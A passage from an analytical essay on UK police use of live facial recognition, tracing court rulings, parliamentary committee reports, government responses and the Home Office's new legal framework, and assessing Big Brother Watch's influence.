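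The Met's policy allowed the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in operations to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggested that a particular person would be present. It also set detailed rules on watchlists and authorisation. The judges found these constraints clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, and materially different from the arrangements in Bridges. They excluded much of Carlo's evidence or gave it no weight, saying that she had acted as an advocate and offered opinion rather than fact.

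The High Court stressed that it was not judging the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. Carlo and Thompson had accepted that police could lawfully use it in principle, and had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers this narrow framing to have left significant questions unanswered. Nine days after the judgment, Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026) asked supporters to pay for an appeal. A direct challenge to the proportionality of a whole force's policy would do more to settle the question Bridges left open.

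### Whether rules can answer the objection to scanning everyone

The Met's policy shows that rules can keep people off a watchlist when police have no good reason to look for them, and can make a senior officer justify each location. If Parliament put such rules in law, they could also end differences between forces. In 2023, South Wales Police lent its equipment to Northamptonshire for the Formula 1 race at Silverstone, where police feared that protesters would endanger lives. Baroness Chakrabarti told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that police wanted to arrest only 234 of the 790 people on the watchlist. Travis replied that Northamptonshire had chosen the names under its own policy. A common legal rule could have settled in advance whether the other 556 belonged on the watchlist.

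Better rules can reduce the number of people scanned and give police stronger reasons for scanning them, but none of these rules stops the cameras from scanning everyone who walks past, including people who are not on the list. Signs let some people avoid the cameras, and Chiswick said she had seen many turn round before reaching them. But Butler described a man who covered his face to avoid the cameras and was fined £90, and someone who lives or works on the street may have no practical way to avoid them.

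Whether that is enough depends on how serious one thinks the check is. The Court of Appeal considered its effect negligible, while Carlo compares it to taking everyone's fingerprints at a station. Research could help with part of this disagreement, for instance by measuring whether people avoid protests when they know police will use the cameras, but it could not settle how much privacy a person should give up to help police find someone else.

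Baroness Chakrabarti pointed to a stricter kind of regulation in December 2023, just after EU negotiators had agreed to require a judge's approval for most police use and set a high threshold for the crimes involved. A similar British law could limit live scanning to rare and serious cases. That might satisfy people mainly worried about routine use on busy streets, but not Carlo, who objects to any open use in public.

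## What committees recommended and how governments replied

ITPro's *MPs call for halt of live facial recognition trails* reports that in 2019 the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for police to stop testing live facial recognition until regulations dealt with matters such as bias and data retention. This was two years before Carlo asked peers for a ban. Members were worried about accuracy and privacy, and cited growing evidence from "respected, independent bodies" that the trials might lack a legal basis.

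The MPs wanted a moratorium on trials until the rules existed. No new legislation followed before the Met announced operational use in January 2020.

A policing sub-committee of the Scottish Parliament published its own report on facial recognition the following month. The report drew on inspections of how Police Scotland handled change in general. In 2014 inspectors had told the force to routinely assess how its plans would affect communities, and they repeated the recommendation in 2019 because the force had not carried it out. Big Brother Watch had made a similar complaint to MPs in 2017, saying that forces adopted new tools before the public had debated them.

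### The Lords report of March 2022

The Lords committee was less than a year old when it published *Technology rules?* on 30 March 2022. Baroness Hamwee told peers that this was its first formal report, in the debate published by Parallel Parliament. Members said they had uncovered "a new Wild West" in which technology was developing faster than public awareness and the law, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*.

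The Justice and Home Affairs Committee wanted a national body to regulate AI in the justice system and elsewhere in the public sector. More than 30 bodies already had some part in overseeing these technologies, according to the committee's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022). The committee also called for a compulsory register of algorithms, with penalties for public bodies that refused to comply. This went further than Carlo's request at the hearing, where she supported a central register but did not discuss how to enforce it.

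Police would also have a duty of candour, which would require them to be open about all the AI tools they use. A researcher or defence lawyer could look up a tool in the register, but the duty would make the force responsible for disclosing it even if nobody knew to ask.

Peers also feared that evidence altered by an algorithm could make a criminal trial unfair, and they favoured precise documentation and evaluation by experts, according to *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Carlo had said little about criminal trials when giving evidence.

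The committee examined facial recognition and the Bridges judgment in some detail, as Biometric Update's *Hand wringing about AI spreads to government and big business* noted, but it did not recommend a ban. It wanted a stronger legal framework for advanced technologies in general, "to prevent damage to the rule of law", as quoted by Computer Weekly. Members who disagreed about facial recognition could all support that, including Baroness Hallett and Lord Ricketts, who had both questioned the case for a ban.

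The table compares the group's main requests with the committee's recommendations and the government response.

| Big Brother Watch, 2021 | Lords committee, March 2022 | Government, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition and halt retrospective use until there is legislation | Stronger legal framework, but no ban | No new legislation |
| Ban predictive policing systems that could reinforce discrimination | Stronger legal framework, but no ban | No new legislation |
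| Create a central register of public-sector algorithms | Compulsory register, with penalties | No compulsory register |
| Set stricter rules for buying tools and make bias testing mandatory | National body to regulate AI in the public sector | Rejected the national body |

The government rejected most of the committee's findings, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition law and regulatory framework needed*. The rejection was in line with Malthouse's evidence that January. Ministers therefore turned down the committee's more moderate proposals as well as the group's proposed ban.

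The committee replied to the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, in Baroness Hamwee's *Letter dated 6 July 2022*. Biometric Update reported that the committee was "disheartened" by her response. Peers debated the report that November. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI, named Big Brother Watch and Liberty among the organisations that considered existing guidance insufficient. The minister, Lord Sharpe, was not persuaded.

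### The return to live facial recognition

The Lords committee took up live facial recognition again in December 2023, this time without hearing from Big Brother Watch. The four witnesses were Karen Yeung and one representative each from the Met, South Wales Police and NEC. According to Biometric Update, they told the committee that the technology was accurate enough and improving, but needed a legislative framework.

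In January 2024 the committee wrote to the Home Secretary, James Cleverly. Defsec's *UK Lords Committee questions legality of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) quotes Baroness Hamwee, who said that regulation was not sufficient, oversight was inadequate, and Britain was "an outlier as a democratic state" in how fast it was applying the technology. The committee warned that police might soon link cameras together to search the population of an area as large as Greater London. It wanted ministers to lead a public debate because public support for a controversial technology might not last.

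This letter is better evidence than the 2022 report that members cared about the law itself, not only about false alerts. Police had just told members about far fewer false alerts than Carlo had described in 2021, and members still wanted legislation, though they did not ask police to stop using the technology. According to Computer Weekly, ministers replied that a "comprehensive legal framework" already existed.

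The committee next considered the subject in an inquiry into shoplifting. Big Brother Watch (2024) sent it a submission on 18 September about facial recognition in shops, including the system run by Facewatch, a company that lets retailers check customers against a watchlist. The group had received many reports of staff approaching people the system had flagged and accusing them of crimes. In one case, neither the shop nor Facewatch could produce evidence of the theft that had supposedly put the person on the list.

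A more accurate algorithm would not have helped that person, because the system may have recognised the right face. The problem was the allegation behind the watchlist entry, which a shop can act on without having to prove it in court.

The committee repeated its earlier call for regulation and said it was particularly needed where private companies used technology to prevent crime, which was close to Big Brother Watch's concern. However, the committee had known about the issue for three years, because Liberty had told the 2021 inquiry that private companies were using live facial recognition, often with the police.

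### The Human Rights Committee's letters and report

On 18 December 2025, seven weeks after hearing evidence from Carlo, the Human Rights Committee wrote to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report* says the committee asked about children on watchlists, citing an investigation by Liberty and *The Times* that had found 1,600 instances of police including images of people aged 12 to 18.

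The committee also asked whether the National Physical Laboratory's latest results on racial bias were compatible with human rights law and would change how police used the technology. It asked whether the Home Office planned explicit restrictions or primary legislation, as CADE's *UK human rights committee questions police use of facial recognition on children* reported.

Sarah Jones, the policing minister, replied on 9 February 2026. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, then met William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, and wrote to Mahmood again on 19 March. The committee's letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), returned to racial bias and the legal framework, and also raised mistaken identifications. The policing minister replied again on 11 May.

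The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten oral evidence sessions. The report's summary lists harms that members had heard about, including the use of AI to "scan and recognise people's faces in public places without their consent". Carlo had made much the same objection in October 2025.

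The committee wanted an AI Bill and a new regulator. It also accepted that Parliament should ban some uses of AI outright, and proposed banning subliminal techniques, emotional inference and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The final list of prohibited practices would be decided through a public consultation.

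That list does not name live facial recognition, so whether it covers the technology depends on the meaning of "inappropriate". Carlo would apply the word to any scanning of crowds in public, but the Met could argue that its rules on locations and watchlists make its use appropriate. The committee came closer to the group's position than the Lords committee had, since it accepted the need for bans in principle, but it left the group's most important request to be decided later.

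Police use might instead fall under a second proposal, which would require prior approval for AI systems with a high risk of harming human rights. This check would come before police used a system, whereas Bridges and Thompson had to go to court afterwards. Live facial recognition could still get approval, so the proposal would not satisfy people who object to every scan.

On automated decisions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed more fully with the group's 2021 request about officials who merely tick a box. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself count as meaningful involvement. It also wanted organisations to tell people when they use AI systems that could significantly affect them.

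The government should have replied by 14 November. Three days later, Carlo and other campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that it had not. They asked for an AI Bill that would prohibit technologies "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" and contain no exemptions that weakened protection. Open Rights Group published their complaint on 1 December in *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

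### The Home Office's new legal framework

The Home Office has moved faster on facial recognition than the government has on AI as a whole. On 4 December 2025 it opened a consultation on new legislation for police use of biometrics. Ministers no longer claimed that existing law was enough, but they still favoured the technology. They told Parliament they wanted "to support its adoption with a clearer legal framework" (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025).

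In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch welcomed the consultation, which it considered especially urgent because ministers planned many more deployments. The group explained why police needed a legal framework and how it should apply to the different kinds of facial recognition.

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) closed on 12 February and had promised a response within 12 weeks. The response appeared on 4 November, almost six months late. In July a Lords committee questioned Mahmood about the delay. She said officials were still refining the framework to keep up with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

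In their response, ministers promised a new statutory framework covering other public bodies as well as the police. The UK Government said a single independent body would take over the work of existing watchdogs, with more powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In 2022 ministers had rejected the Lords committee's call for a national body. The new body would have a narrower remit than the one the committee proposed, covering biometrics and similar technologies rather than all AI in the public sector.

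If a police force broke the rules, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop it from using a technology, though ministers expect this only in extreme cases. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, which is close to what Big Brother Watch requested in 2021. Police and private companies would each have a legal code of practice, and the companies' code would cover shops that use facial recognition, the subject of the group's 2024 submission.

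The law would also require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", meaning officers could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people could be in the area. How much this would restrict them depends on what evidence they would need. In central London, officers could reasonably believe on almost any day that somebody they wanted might walk past. Requiring specific information about a particular person would rule out far more deployments.

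The government's examples include the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their legal conditions. The other 79 were also on a watchlist, but their checks led to no such arrest. A law written around "wanted people" would need to specify whether police may use live cameras for this kind of check.

Ministers do not intend the framework to reduce police use. They have already spent £11 million tripling the number of live facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. They also reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the previous year during the fixed-camera pilot. Without figures for similar areas, this is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall.

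Webster welcomed the plans but listed what was still missing. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the Act and which ones ministers would leave to the code. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill that would contain the framework.

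The government has also promised a public registry of the AI tools that police use, which would partly meet the call from Big Brother Watch and the Lords committee for a register covering the whole public sector. The Home Office did not mention the registry in its November announcement. The registry's usefulness will depend on whether forces have to list every tool, including those they are only testing, and whether they publish their bias tests and equality assessments with each entry.

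### The group's influence

The committees' main finding was that police were using these tools without adequate law. That finding is hard to credit to Big Brother Watch, because MPs had said the same about facial recognition in 2019 and the Court of Appeal had identified gaps in the rules in 2020. The group was also one of many sources of evidence for the Lords inquiry.

Others supported several of its requests. Yeung, who sat beside Carlo at the October 2021 hearing, also wanted mandatory transparency, and Liberty complained in its submission about the secrecy around live facial recognition. Either could have led the committee to recommend a compulsory register without Carlo's evidence. Yeung was probably the more influential witness over the whole period, since the Lords committee invited her back in 2023 and the Human Rights Committee later appointed her as its special adviser.

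Committees often note witnesses' views without adopting them, so a citation in a committee report would not show that the committee agreed with the evidence. For example, Horizon Digital Economy's *Submission of research evidence features in House of Lords Report* announced that evidence from four academics appeared in *Technology rules?*, in a paragraph where peers "note the view of witnesses" on the EU's proposed AI law. Lord Clement-Jones's reference to Big Brother Watch in the 2022 debate shows that a peer found its position useful, but he was not on the committee and spoke after it had reported.

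Personal connections do not explain much either. Baroness Chakrabarti declared that she had worked with Carlo, and Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance* reports that she later joined that call. The Lords committee therefore had a sympathetic member in both 2021 and 2023, but it still did not recommend a ban.

The best evidence of influence would be a recommendation that only Big Brother Watch had asked for, or a member saying that its evidence had changed their mind. The committee's emphasis on private companies in the shoplifting inquiry comes closest, because it followed soon after the group's submission on Facewatch, but Liberty's earlier evidence weakens that example. The Human Rights Committee's letter of December 2025 relied on work by Liberty, *The Times* and the National Physical Laboratory.

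The group may have had more effect by supplying cases and keeping members' attention on the subject. The Romford schoolboy and Durham's marketing data make it harder for a minister to treat the risks as hypothetical. But such examples support regulation at least as much as a ban, because a member who hears about a wrongful stop can reasonably ask for better rules first.
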